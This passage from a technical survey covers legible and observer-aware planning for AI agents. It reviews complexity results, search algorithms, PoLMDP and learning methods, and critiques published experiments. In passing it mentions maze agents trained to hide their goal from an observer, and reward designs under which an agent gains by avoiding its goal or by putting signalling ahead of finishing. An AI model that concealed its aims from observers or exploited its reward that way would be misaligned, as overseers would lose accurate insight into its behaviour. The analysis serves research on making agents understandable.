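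In the example, she also considers two auxiliary types, one to mark the end of the process and a dummy to keep her beliefs summing to 1. Her belief in each of the four types starts at 0.25. Suppose chance makes x false. Her belief in type x falls to zero and, if she considers the move equally likely under the other types, her belief in each of them rises to a third. The agent then makes y true, which leaves type y possible. The process ends, which rules out the end marker, so her belief is now 0.5 in type y and 0.5 in the dummy. These beliefs correspond to "x false, y true", which satisfies the formula, so the reward is 1.

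The agent can always choose the opposite of x, so the statement is true and the agent's best policy has a value of 1. If the agent had to choose y before x was set at random ("there is a y such that for every x they differ"), the two would match half the time, so the statement would be false and the best value would be 0.5. A planner that could quickly tell whether an OAMDP has a policy with a value of 1 could therefore quickly decide whether any statement of this kind is true.

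The reward in this proof can be any logical formula about the observer's belief, while the reward in a legible MDP is based on the belief's distance to certainty. The observer in the proof also rules out types completely, which a softmax observer never does from the agent's choice of action alone. The theorem therefore applies to OAMDPs in general, and the proof does not show whether the legibility reward alone makes planning equally hard.

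Even so, an OAMDP with a Bayesian observer is easier to solve than an I-POMDP with a fixed depth of reasoning, which researchers consider doubly exponential. In the simplest case, doubly exponential work grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem. That is about 4 billion for n = 5 and more than 10¹⁹ for n = 6. An OAMDP is about as hard as a POMDP with a limited number of steps. Both are PSPACE-complete, so a computer can translate one into the other using logical formulas, but Miura and Zilberstein don't expect the translation to be useful in practice.

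Planning remains hard even when the policy is simple. A stationary policy chooses actions based only on the physical state, ignoring the observer's belief and the history. In an ordinary MDP, the best policy can be stationary and is relatively easy to find, but in an OAMDP, a stationary policy may be much worse than the best one. Miura and Zilberstein prove that deciding whether a good stationary policy exists for an OAMDP is NP-hard, even if actions never fail. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution.

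This proof also uses a logical formula, but one without "for every" or "there is". The agent goes through the formula clause by clause and gives each variable a value wherever it appears, so it could make x true in one clause and false in another. The observer's belief again records every choice, and the agent gets a reward only if it never gives the same variable two different values. Nothing in this problem is random, so uncertain outcomes can't be the only source of the difficulty.

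### What exact and sampled search could solve

Theorems of this kind concern the worst case, and a particular problem may be much easier. To see what was feasible, Miura and Zilberstein tried two general search methods on their maze, blocks and crosswalk problems. Both methods start at the initial state and build a tree in which the agent's choices alternate with chance outcomes.

AO* is an exact method that extends the best partial plan found so far wherever it is incomplete, covering every possible outcome. It revises its estimates for earlier steps as it explores later ones. With a good optimistic estimate of what unexplored branches are worth, AO* can skip most of the tree and still guarantee finding the best policy. Miura and Zilberstein thought such estimates would be hard to find for so many kinds of observer-aware behaviour, and used none.

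UCT samples the tree. It simulates one history after another, and at each choice picks the action with the highest score:

average reward so far + C √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the number of times the search has reached this point in the tree, n is the number of times it has tried this action there, and C controls how much it explores. After 100 visits, with C = 1, an action tried 50 times gets a bonus of 0.43 and one tried only 5 times gets 1.36. The search therefore spends most of its time on promising actions while still trying the others occasionally. To estimate the value of a new point in the tree, it simulates what would happen if the agent just carried out its task from there. UCT will eventually find the best policy, but if the search stops early, there is no guarantee of how good its policy will be.

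With a limit of 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory per problem, AO* failed to produce a policy for the legible maze or for the crosswalk in which the pedestrian doesn't know whether the car is aware of her. The maze has nine actions with up to three outcomes each, so its tree can grow by a factor of 27 at every step. AO* did better on the blocks problems, where it could rule out much of the tree.

Miura and Zilberstein ran UCT with up to 100,000 simulations. In every problem but one, it did better than the policy that only pursues the task. The exception was the maze in which the agent tries to look purposeful, because going straight to the goal was already the best way to look purposeful.

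Planning more steps ahead usually made the problems harder. The two exceptions were the crosswalk problem where the pedestrian doesn't know the distance, and a blocks problem that combined showing a capability with looking purposeful. In both, the agent could change the observer's belief enough in its first few steps that later steps added little.

Miura and Zilberstein conclude that UCT returned good approximate policies. UCT did better than an agent that ignored its observer, but where AO* failed, there was no exact answer to compare UCT's policies with, so the results don't show how close they were to optimal.

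The reported times also exclude computing the Q-value for each combination of state, action and type. The crosswalk problem has only 17,050 of these values, but a problem with many more states or possible goals would have far more.

### Later methods

Messages make the search tree wider. In the maze with coloured goals, the agent has nine actions and up to five messages (including silence), so there are up to 45 combinations at every step. UCT has to try each combination at least once, even though telling the observer that a green goal is blue is a bad idea whichever way the agent moves.

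In their 2024 paper, Miura and Zilberstein therefore split each step into two choices. In one version, the search picks a message, then an action. If the message "blue" gives a poor result, the search can mostly ignore it without trying all nine actions with it. The other version picks the action first.

They tested both versions on 60 random maze problems and 30 random problems in which a robot arm sorts rubbish. In half of the mazes, the agent was trying to hide its goal. The agent planned again at every step, with 10,000 simulations each time, instead of working out a complete policy in advance. Splitting the choices helped in some problems, most clearly in the rubbish sorting, made little difference in most others, and did worse in only a few.

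Splitting makes the search more efficient but still doesn't show how far the result is from the best policy. In 2024, Miura and colleagues developed two methods with theoretical guarantees, both using a regular grid of beliefs. The first, Grid-VI, applies value iteration to pairs of state and belief. With two types and steps of 0.1, the observer can have only 11 beliefs, so the crosswalk has 18,755 such pairs, which value iteration can easily handle.

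An updated belief will usually fall between grid points, and rounding it could hide what the observer learns. If each action raised the belief by 0.04 and the planner rounded to the nearest tenth every time, the rounded belief would never change. The grid also grows quickly with the number of types. With steps of 0.1, it has 1,001 points for five types and 92,378 for ten, and the planner must combine each point with every physical state.

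Their second method, Grid-RTDP, uses the same grid but updates only part of it, concentrating on pairs that look promising based on estimates of their value. Miura and colleagues report that, when stopped early, Grid-RTDP performed about as well as the existing approach without guarantees, presumably UCT.

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) does not use a grid. It adapts heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a POMDP algorithm that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value and explores where the gap between them matters most. Because the value can jump between similar beliefs, the adapted algorithm stores separate bounds for each pair of state and belief it visits. These bounds can be very loose at first. If the worst possible reward is −1.41 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the total is initially known only to lie between −141 and 0.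 The search narrows this range, and the remaining gap is the most by which the best policy could outperform the current one. The method was designed for observers with a partial view, but it also applies to observers who see everything, because any OAMDP that uses the BST update can be rewritten in the form the method requires.

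## Replacing the observer's belief with a reward for each action

Sampling, belief grids and bounds make it faster to plan over beliefs, but the planner still has to track the observer's belief. Faria and colleagues remove that belief from the planning problem. Their policy legible MDP (PoLMDP), published as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2024, is an ordinary MDP in which the agent gets a fixed reward for each combination of state and action. The reward is higher the more strongly that combination points to the true goal.

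### The algorithm

A PoLMDP has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor as the task. A planner solves it in three steps:

1. For every possible goal θ, solve the ordinary MDP for that goal and store the Q-values.
2. For every state s and action a, calculate the score r(s, a) = exp(β Q(s, a | θ*)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a | θ)), where the sum runs over all the goals.
3. Solve one more MDP with r as the reward.

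Solving the last MDP gives the legible policy. The score is between 0 and 1, and it is high when an action is worth much more to an agent with the true goal than to an agent with any other goal.

In the four-cell grid, with β = 1 and a robot heading for B, the first move up scores 0.69 and the first move right scores 0.24. At β = 0, every action scores 0.5, so the policy is arbitrary. When β is very high, an action scores close to 1 if it is worth more for the true goal than for every rival, and close to 0 if it is worth more for some rival.

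The largest maze in Faria and colleagues' tests has 5,625 cells, five actions and six goals. The first step solves one MDP per goal, producing 168,750 Q-values, and the last step solves a seventh MDP of the same size. In a legible MDP for the same maze, a planner would have about 3.5 billion possible histories to consider after ten actions. Restricting beliefs to a grid with increments of 0.1 would still leave 16.9 million pairs of cell and belief.

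The legible MDP needs the same Q-values to predict what its observer will think, so PoLMDP saves computation in the last step, not the first. The Q-values can also be reused, so if the robot gets a new goal from the same list, the planner only has to repeat the second and third steps.

Li's (2026) review, *The Legibility Methods in Agent Systems*, describes the saving as a reduction from PSPACE-complete to PSPACE. That can't be right, because every PSPACE-complete problem is already in PSPACE. An ordinary MDP can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, and PoLMDP solves one MDP per goal plus one more.

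PoLMDP quickly finds a policy that ignores the observer's belief. This doesn't conflict with Miura and Zilberstein's proof that planning for an observer stays hard even for such policies, because PoLMDP maximises a different reward. How well the policy serves the original purpose depends on how well that reward replaces the belief.

*Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes PoLMDP as simple to compute and implement, but notes that it requires the optimal policy for the current goal. This policy is difficult to provide when several agents are learning at once, because each agent's policy keeps changing.

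### Scoring each step by itself

Faria and colleagues argue that decisions in an MDP are independent events. An agent's choice depends on its current state and not on how it got there, so they reason that the observer only needs to look at the current state and action.

The premise is true of an agent whose goal we know, but the observer doesn't know the goal. Suppose someone draws balls from one of two bags, putting each ball back before drawing the next. Earlier draws don't help us predict the next one if we already know which bag it is, but every draw is evidence when we are trying to work that out.

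An agent that ignores earlier evidence will keep signalling to an observer who is already convinced. In the earlier example with three junctions, the third detour hardly changed the observer's belief. The PoLMDP agent gets a reward of 0.88 for each detour and 0.50 each time it goes straight, so the third detour earns as much as the first. It also can't adapt to what the observer currently suspects, which the agent with two lanes and three goals had to do.

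The agent's position makes up for some of this, because it reflects where the agent has been going. Suppose that moves never fail, each costs 1, nothing is discounted, β is 1, and all the goals are equally far from the start. The score for a move then equals the observer's belief after that move under Dragan and colleagues' path formula, since both depend only on the remaining distance to each goal. In the earlier example of a robot going straight from (0, 0) to (−3, 4), the rewards for moves of one unit would be 0.69, 0.86, 0.96 and 0.99, the same as the beliefs.

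PoLMDP therefore has the same problem with accidents as the path formula. After a gust moves a drone, all of the drone's later scores depend on its new position, as if it had meant to go there.

In Faria and colleagues' mazes this can't happen, because a robot whose move fails stays where it is. In his doctoral thesis, *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions*, Faria (2023) explains that a robot that veered off course might have affected the measured legibility in unforeseen ways. That is a sensible choice for a first experiment, but it leaves out the kind of uncertainty that is hardest for this reward.

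### The link to the legible MDP

Faria and colleagues relate their reward to the legible MDP through the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions:

TV(b, b*) = ½ Σ |b(θ) − b*(θ)|

Since b* gives θ* a probability of 1 and every other goal 0, the term for θ* is 1 − b(θ*). For every other goal the term is just b(θ), and these terms also add up to 1 − b(θ*), because all the probabilities sum to 1. Half of the total is

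TV(b, b*) = 1 − b(θ*)

The formula in the preprint has an extra −1, presumably a misprint, since the thesis prints the same formula without it.

The reward in a legible MDP is the negative of the distance, so here the reward is b(θ*) − 1. If the PoLMDP score were equal to the observer's belief in the true goal, b(θ*), the two rewards would differ only by a constant of 1.

PoLMDP avoids relying on the agent's history because Faria and colleagues replaced the observer's belief with a score for each action. Li writes that it does so by using total variation instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But an agent rewarded by negative total variation, b(θ*) − 1, at each step would still have to know the observer's belief b, which depends on everything the observer has seen. With two goals, the Euclidean distance that Miura and Zilberstein use is √2 times the total variation distance, so switching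 from one to the other only rescales the reward.

### The score is not the observer's belief

Faria and colleagues derive the score from Bayes' rule with equal initial beliefs, so one might expect it to match the belief of a softmax observer who started out undecided and saw only the current step.

It doesn't match in general, because the two calculations make different comparisons. The softmax observer asks how good an action is compared with the other actions available in the same state, and she does this separately for each goal. The PoLMDP score compares the Q-values of a single action under different goals and never looks at the alternatives. In symbols, her belief after one step is

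b(θ) ∝ exp(β [Q(s, a | θ) − U(s | θ)])

where U(s | θ) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a′ | θ)), with the sum over all available actions a′. This is a smoothed version of the value of the best action. It measures how good the state itself is for an agent with goal θ, and the PoLMDP score leaves it out.

If the state is equally good for every goal, as in the original three-action example, U cancels and the score equals the belief. A modified version of the example adds 3 to all the Q-values for goal A, as if A were three steps closer.

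| Action | Belief in A after one step | Score for A, original Q-values | Score for A, Q-values for A raised by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Straight | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Right | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

The observer's beliefs stay the same, because an agent whose goal is A still has the same reasons to prefer one action to another. She still learns nothing about the goal from seeing the agent go straight, but that action now scores 0.95. Even going right, which would make her fairly sure that the goal is B, scores 0.73.

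The four-cell grid has the opposite bias for a robot going to B, because the robot starts one step from A and two steps from B. A first move up scores 0.69, although the softmax observer's belief in B would rise to 0.81. A first move right scores 0.24, and the observer's belief in B would be 0.36.

The PoLMDP agent is therefore rewarded for being in states that are good for its true goal and bad for the others, as well as for making informative choices. The score roughly fits an observer who glances at the robot once and assumes that robots are usually found near what they want. If she saw it beside the coffee machine, she would guess that it wanted coffee, even if it was turning away. Many people might reason like this when they have missed the start of a movement, but the observer in a legible MDP would not, because she has watched from the beginning.

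A planner could avoid the mismatch without making the reward depend on the history again. It could calculate the softmax observer's belief after a single step, including U, and use that as the reward for each state and action. This would take about as much computation as PoLMDP. But the agent would have less reason to approach its goal, because it would get only 0.50 for any necessary step that gave the observer no information. In PoLMDP, the bias towards good states gives the agent a reason to approach its goal. The agent needs this because its own reward doesn't include the reward for completing the task.

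### Costs that cancel

If an action has the same cost for every goal, that cost lowers all the action's Q-values equally and doesn't change its score. Faria's thesis describes a PoLMDP robot as optimising both the underlying cost function and its expressiveness, but this is true only of costs that differ between goals.

The extra penalty of 100 considered earlier changes the Q-values for going left in the three-action example to −105 for A and −107 for B, but the score is still 0.88, so a PoLMDP agent's reward would not discourage it from taking that detour.

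The δ rule that Miura and Zilberstein use against the same problem would be easy to add to PoLMDP, because the algorithm's first step already computes the Q-values the rule needs. Without a rule like this, a PoLMDP car might learn to signal where it is going with manoeuvres that are equally dangerous whatever its destination.

### Does the robot have a reason to arrive?

Every PoLMDP reward is positive. If the task ends when the robot reaches its goal, the rewards end too, so the robot may collect more reward by staying away from the goal.

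Suppose goal A is at the left end of a corridor and goal B is four steps to its right. The robot's goal is A, and it is one step away. Moves never fail and cost 1 each in the two goal MDPs, β is 1 and γ is 0.9. The robot gets a reward of 0.96 for stepping into A and 0.82 for each step it spends doing nothing.

| What happens at A | Total reward for going to A now | Total reward for waiting forever |
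|---|---|---|
| The task ends | 0.96 | 8.23 |
| The robot stays and keeps collecting rewards | 9.81 | 8.23 |
| The task ends, and every reward is 1 lower | −0.04 | −1.77 |

In the first row the robot never goes in. In the second it goes in immediately, because it gets 0.98 per step for staying at A, more than it can get anywhere else in the corridor. (This assumes that staying at A costs nothing for a robot whose goal is A.)

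The third row uses b(θ*) − 1, the reward that follows from the total variation distance, with the score in place of the belief. If the task never ends, subtracting 1 doesn't affect which policy is best, because it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount. If the task does end, the constant determines whether another step is a bonus or a penalty.

Faria and colleagues don't state in the preprint how they treat goal states, or which values of β and γ they use. Their policies evidently did reach the goal, since PoLMDP found a sequence of decisions from the start to the goal in every test. That suggests their setup resembles the second row. Anyone who applies the method to a task that ends on arrival should subtract the 1 or add a penalty for each step.

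The agent can also have very little incentive to reach the goal. At β = 4, the robot in the corridor would get 0.998 for each step of waiting and almost exactly 1 for each step at A. A planner that stopped its calculations a little early might miss the difference. Rewards based on beliefs can cause a similar problem. In one grid in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, the rewards became small once the observer strongly believed in the right goal, which made it harder for the solver to settle on a policy that was sure to reach it. Adding a second reward solved this.

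### The comparison in mazes

Faria and colleagues tested how PoLMDP and the legible MDP performed as the problem grew. They used mazes where the robot could move in four directions or do nothing.

One set of tests used a maze with 25 rows and 25 columns and varied the number of goals from 3 to 10. The other used mazes with 40, 100, 625, 1,600, 2,500, 3,600 and 5,625 states. These all had six goals except the smallest, which came from Miura and Zilberstein's work and had room for only three. For each maze, the researchers sampled 250 pairs of starting position and goal, and gave each method up to two hours per pair. They measured how long each method took to find a sequence of decisions from start to goal, and how legible the sequence was on average, using both PoLMDP's score and the legible MDP's reward.

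PoLMDP solved every pair. The legible MDP failed on 4 to 13 per cent of pairs in the mazes with up to 100 states, and on roughly 40 to 60 per cent in most of the larger mazes. PoLMDP was also faster on the pairs that both methods solved, and its time grew much more slowly as the mazes got larger.

Each method was slightly more legible by its own measure, but neither difference was significant. Faria's thesis states this conclusion for the tests with different numbers of goals, but does not state one about legibility as the mazes got bigger.

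The failure rates are the strongest part of this evidence because they count all 250 pairs. The averages for time and legibility use only 100 pairs per setting, because the legible MDP had failed so often that 100 was the largest number available in every setting. The researchers sorted the results by running time, removed slow ones, and drew 100 at random where more than 100 were left. Even in a setting with a failure rate of 4 per cent, this discarded 140 of the 240 pairs that both methods had solved.

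Leaving out the failed runs makes the legible MDP look faster than it is. If half its runs took 30 minutes and the other half hit the two-hour limit, the average would be 30 minutes without the failures and more than 75 minutes with them. PoLMDP's speed advantage is therefore probably larger than the averages suggest, especially in the settings where the legible MDP failed most often.

We can't tell which method the selection favours on legibility. It kept the pairs that the legible MDP could solve quickly, and many of these probably had the start close to the goal. A short trip leaves little room for one route to be much clearer than another, so we would expect the methods to score about the same. The pairs most likely to have been excluded are long trips past several rival goals, where it should matter more that only one method keeps track of what the observer already believes.

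Faria's thesis describes the legible MDP as relying on UCT, the sampling search. The experiment therefore compared PoLMDP's solution to a simplified problem with an approximate solution to the full problem. An exact solution of the legible MDP couldn't have scored worse than PoLMDP on the total it was built to maximise. PoLMDP's close result on that total may reflect the limits of two hours of UCT as much as the quality of the PoLMDP score.

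The reported measures also leave out the length and cost of the routes. Legibility was an average over each sequence, so a robot could raise it by taking a longer route, and readers can't check whether one method did this more than the other.

*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) cites this comparison as a reason for using PoLMDP, which it describes as faster than other state-of-the-art approaches at the same level of legibility. The speed claim is well supported, but only against the legible MDP solved by UCT, the one other method in the comparison. In his thesis, Faria calls the legible MDP the only other framework for legible decisions in stochastic environments. Miura and colleagues' grid methods and the adapted HSVI came later, so the result doesn't cover them. The claim of equal legibility is much less well supported because it depends on a non-significant difference among the easier pairs.

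It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond mazes. In the abstract of the journal version, Faria and colleagues refer to "several scenarios of varying complexity" but don't name any other environment. In a maze, the goals are places and every move carries the same penalty, so an agent that gets closer to its goal than to the others usually also makes that goal clearer. But in the blocks problem, a robot building ARMS can get closer to finishing by removing S first, which tells the observer nothing about its goal. A domain like that would be a harder test of whether the score can replace the belief.

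## Learning legible policies and using them in teams

PoLMDP and the legible MDP both need a model that gives the probability of every outcome of every action. An agent without such a model can use reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, observes the rewards and gradually shifts its policy towards the actions that led to higher rewards. In Q-learning, a common version, the agent keeps an estimate of every Q-value. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state.

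If people's responses affect the reward, a learning agent may learn to be legible without a model of the observer. Busch, Grizou and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, had a humanoid robot learn a joint task with thirty people. The robot became legible when it was rewarded for efficiency, presumably because people who recognised its goal sooner could do their own part sooner. But this kind of training takes people's time, and *SLOT-V* (2022) notes that a policy learned directly from observers doesn't transfer easily to new environments.

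### Penalising actions that suit other policies

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, add legibility after training. Their agent first learns a separate policy for each task it might have to do. An observer who knows these policies tries to work out which one the agent is following. They define a policy as legible if the observer can tell it apart from the others.

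Regularisation means adding a term to what an algorithm maximises, to steer it away from unwanted solutions. Here the agent adjusts the Q-values of the policy it is following:

Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a | θ*) + w log b(θ* | s, a)

Here θ* is the true policy, and b(θ* | s, a) is the probability that an initially undecided observer would assign to it after seeing only this state and action. The logarithm of this probability is zero if the observer would be certain of θ* and negative otherwise, so the second term is a penalty, scaled by the weight w. By Bayes' rule, the penalty is largest for actions that other policies would probably choose and the true policy probably wouldn't.

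The earlier choice between left, straight and right shows the effect of the weight. The agent is heading for A, and the observer expects it to follow a softmax policy with β = 1.

| Action | Q-value for A | Belief in A | Adjusted value, w = 1 | Adjusted value, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −5 | 0.88 | −5.13 | −5.25 |
| Straight | −4 | 0.50 | −4.69 | −5.39 |
| Right | −7 | 0.12 | −9.13 | −11.25 |

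At w = 1 the agent still goes straight. It starts to prefer the detour when w passes about 1.77.

Unlike the PoLMDP score, the adjusted value includes the agent's own task. If going left carried an extra penalty of 100 for both goals, this agent would go left only if w were above 200. The weight also limits how much the agent gives up at each step. If its best action suits all of n candidate policies equally, no other action can reduce the penalty by more than w log n, which is 1.39 for four candidates and w = 1.

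However, the method looks ahead only for the task, because the Q-value includes future rewards but the penalty covers only the present action. An agent would therefore not take an ambiguous step now to reach a place where it could make its goal obvious. Like PoLMDP, the method also ignores what the observer has already learned.

### The coloured tunnels

Persiani and Hellström first tried their method on an empty 7-by-7 grid with goals in three corners. Agents following the ordinary policies walked to a wall next to the goal and then along it. Those following the legible policies chose a wall that didn't also lead to another goal, or kept to the middle.

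The main experiment used a simulated tunnel 200 cells long and 12 wide, with obstacles and patches of different colours. As the agent travels along the tunnel, it can move up, move down or stay level, and it sees 20 cells ahead. It earns 1 for each cell of its own colour and loses 10 for hitting an obstacle, which also ends the run. Other colours don't affect its reward.

A deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates Q-values) learned the task from 30,000 random tunnels with one colour each. Persiani and Hellström then overlaid four such tunnels. Giving the network one colour's map at a time produced four candidate policies. The table shows averages over 200 runs, with rewards given as a share of the most the agent could have collected.

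| Weight w | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from its own colour | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Reward available from other colours | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Runs completed | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Observer's belief in the true policy | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The agent learned to avoid other colours, although no rule required this. Without the penalty, the observer's average belief was 0.30, little better than the 0.25 she would get by guessing among four policies. Most of the improvement had occurred by w = 1. Each belief is based on a single step, so an observer who remembered the whole run could be much more certain.

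Persiani and Hellström conclude that the agent performs noticeably worse only at high weights. That describes the reward from its own colour better than the crashes, which rose from 1 per cent of runs to 5 per cent at the smallest weight and 13 per cent at the largest. One likely reason for the extra crashes is that all four policies swerve around obstacles, so swerving is ambiguous and is penalised. At w = 5, an action that suits all four policies equally incurs a penalty of 6.9, not far below the 10 for a crash. In some of their plotted paths, the agent also avoids another colour so strictly that it misses its own.

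Persiani and Hellström's description of the test doesn't fully explain what the observer expected. They write that agent and observer both use a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value. But if the observer expected only such actions, the penalty for a detour would be infinite, and the agent would never change its behaviour. The observer presumably gave other actions some probability too, as a softmax observer would. It was also a program using the agent's own Q-values, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would recognise the colour.

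### Tasks without a destination

The agent leaves the tunnel at the same end whichever colour it is after, so an observer who compared destinations, as in Dragan and colleagues' formula, would give every colour the same probability.

Comparing policies avoids this problem. An observer can estimate how likely each policy is to produce an action even if the task never ends, as with the robot that keeps a warehouse tidy. The method needs only Q-values, which discounting keeps finite when the rewards go on forever. A task with a destination is the special case in which the reward is in one place.

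Persiani and Hellström contrast this with earlier reinforcement learning methods that required goals and a measure of distance between states. PoLMDP has the same advantage, since it also defines each objective by a reward function.

*The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) makes the method part of a larger architecture. The agent has two Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities. One describes how the agent chooses its actions, and the other describes how the agent thinks the observer explains them. Both have the same variables and links, but the probabilities may differ.

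An agent is legible when it reduces the divergence between the networks' goals, and predictable when it reduces the divergence between their plans. It can use the same measure to choose an explanation, picking the one that reduces the divergence most. In an early trial in the tunnels, the agent explained itself by highlighting cells, and it picked out its own colour and the obstacles but not the other colours.

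Giving both networks the same structure makes them easy to compare, but a human observer may not think in terms of the agent's variables. Persiani and Hellström reply that one could always build a larger model containing both ways of thinking. Whoever builds that model would still have to find out how the observer thinks.

### Learning legibility from demonstrations

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Automate Legibility through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a function that scores legibility from examples. They argue that experts who assign such scores by hand are subjective and inconsistent, and that the job becomes unmanageable in complex problems. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. (Researchers can also use legible demonstrations to teach a learner what the task is, which is a separate application.)

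According to Li, the method starts with two sets of demonstrations, one of efficient behaviour and one of legible behaviour. It estimates a reward function R from the first and a legibility function L from the second, then combines them with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

combined reward = ω R + (1 − ω) L

The program puts several such combinations into a table and applies non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller ones. One smaller table gives the final R and L, and the other gives the adjusted weight.

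Suppose there are three actions, for which R is (4, 2, 0) and L is (0, 2, 4). With ω = 0.75 the combined scores are (3, 2, 1), and with ω = 0.25 they are (1, 2, 3). From these two lists, the factorisation could recover the original R and L, but it could also return the lists themselves, with weights of 1 and 0, and fit just as well. Factorisation alone therefore can't separate efficiency from legibility, and the result depends heavily on the initial estimates.

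Zeng and colleagues tested inverse reinforcement learning on legibility alone and then on both functions together, and they report supporting results in several problem domains. Someone still has to decide which demonstrations count as legible, and that decision may be as subjective as the scores it replaces. A close match to the demonstrations therefore would not by itself show that observers recognise the goal sooner. *SLOT-V* also points out that optimal demonstrations of legible behaviour can be hard to obtain.

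*SLOT-V* describes an earlier method in which Zhao and colleagues instead modelled the observer. They used demonstrations to train a neural network to predict which goal an observer would expect after seeing part of a robot arm's movement. They then used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. The reward therefore depends on what an observer would infer, which may not be true of a legibility score for each action.

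### Teams in which every agent is legible

Legible behaviour can reduce a team's total effort, even when it means more work for the agent being watched. In an example from *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, a leader knows which exit two agents should meet at, and its follower has to work this out by watching. If the leader takes the shortest route, the follower can't tell two of the exits apart for the first five steps and ends up trailing behind. The two agents then need 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can take a shortcut, and they need 16.

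Liu and colleagues base their method on the I-POMDP. Each agent estimates its teammates' goals and what they believe about its own. An agent can look up its teammates' estimates if they train together, but has to infer them from its teammates' actions if they train separately. With several teammates, it takes a weighted average.

After each step, the agent receives its task reward plus a bonus for making its goal clearer:

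new reward = r + w × [D(belief before) − D(belief after)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a teammate's belief and certainty in the true goal. If D is −log b(θ*), raising that belief from 0.5 to 0.88 earns 0.57w, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 earns only 0.04w. The agent therefore has little reason to keep signalling to a teammate who is already convinced. (The paper prints the divergence the other way round, which would make it infinite until the teammate was completely certain, so the program presumably uses this version or something close to it.)

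Liu and colleagues try to prove that an agent can't gain by going in circles to collect the bonus. The proof requires teammates to hold the same belief whenever the agent returns to the same place, but Bayesian teammates don't, because they remember what they have seen. The proof also leaves out discounting. With γ = 0.9, a loop that takes the belief from 0.5 to 0.88 and back earns 0.06w, because the loss comes a step later than the gain. In practice, the penalty for moving would usually outweigh such a small gain.

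The algorithm gives every agent the bonus, so it trains a whole team of legible agents. That makes sense when one designer controls the team, but not when a legible robot joins people or machines that weren't trained to be legible.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in a maze of 10 by 16 cells with four exits, where agents gained 1 for reaching the right exit together and lost 0.1 for each move. Legible agents using Q-learning with w = 0.01 scored 0.89, compared with 0.54 for agents that used Q-learning independently and 0.49 for the best of four specialised multi-agent methods. Without the bonus, the follower identified the exit in fewer than 70 per cent of episodes and needed nearly half the trip to do so. At the highest weights, it was right almost every time, after about a quarter of the trip.

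Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 made the agents' behaviour clearer, and the follower recognised the exit even sooner. But the score fell sharply because the agents had begun to put signalling ahead of finishing.

The gap between 0.89 and 0.54 probably overstates what legibility contributed, because the agents in the new method also explicitly infer each other's goals and the independent learners don't. A fairer comparison keeps the inference and removes only the bonus. In that comparison, the bonus raised the success rate from 15 to 20 per cent with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, and by about 10 percentage points with a deep Q-network. Both versions scored below zero in the maze, worse than the independent learners.

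The second test had three agents and six landmarks in a continuous space. Only the first agent knew the target. The second could watch only the first, and the third only the second. The best legible version scored −1.39, against −1.88 for the best conventional method. A legible version based on a deep Q-network also scored −1.88, so the result seems to depend heavily on the learning algorithm. Liu and colleagues designed both tasks to reward early recognition of goals and acknowledge that performance in other environments is unknown.

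### A legible leader with an ordinary follower

*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025), by Faria, Melo and Paiva, drops the assumption that every agent is legible. In its experiments, a team of two must complete its objectives in a set order. The leader knows the order, and the follower uses Bayesian inference to work out the next objective. The follower always uses an ordinary policy, while the leader uses either an ordinary policy or one trained on the PoLMDP reward.

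In the first stage of training, all the agents learn the best joint policy for the task, with access to one another's actions. In the second, the leader trains again on the legible reward while the follower's policy stays fixed, so that the leader learns to signal to a teammate that behaves normally. After training, each agent acts on its own.

In the foraging task, two agents had to collect six food items on a square grid. Neither could lift an item alone, so a follower that went to the wrong place delayed both. The researchers ran 250 simulations with each kind of leader on each of seven grid sizes. In the pursuit task, two hunters had to catch seven prey that always moved as far from the hunters as they could. The researchers ran 200 simulations per condition. The table shows all the pursuit grids, but only the foraging grids where the legible leader did not significantly speed up the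 team.

| Task and grid | Steps, ordinary leader | Steps, legible leader | Did the follower recognise targets sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 5×5 | 39 | 38 | Yes |
| Foraging, 8×8 | 55 | 54 | Yes |
| Pursuit, 10×10 | 113 | 90 | Yes |
| Pursuit, 15×15 | About 135 | About 135 | Yes |
| Pursuit, 20×20 | About 315 | About 315 | No |

On the other five foraging grids, from 6×6 to 20×20, teams with a legible leader finished significantly sooner, but the advantage was modest. The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen run with a legible leader beat a randomly chosen run with an ordinary leader 57 to 60 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. In pursuit on the 10×10 grid, the figure was 79 per cent.

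The follower's inference improved more clearly. In foraging it recognised each item half a step to a full step sooner on grids up to 8×8, and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on larger ones, where the leader had more room to choose a distinctive route. (For the 5×5 grid the paper prints a p-value of 0.08 but calls the difference significant. The test statistic corresponds to about 0.008, so the printed value is presumably a misprint.)

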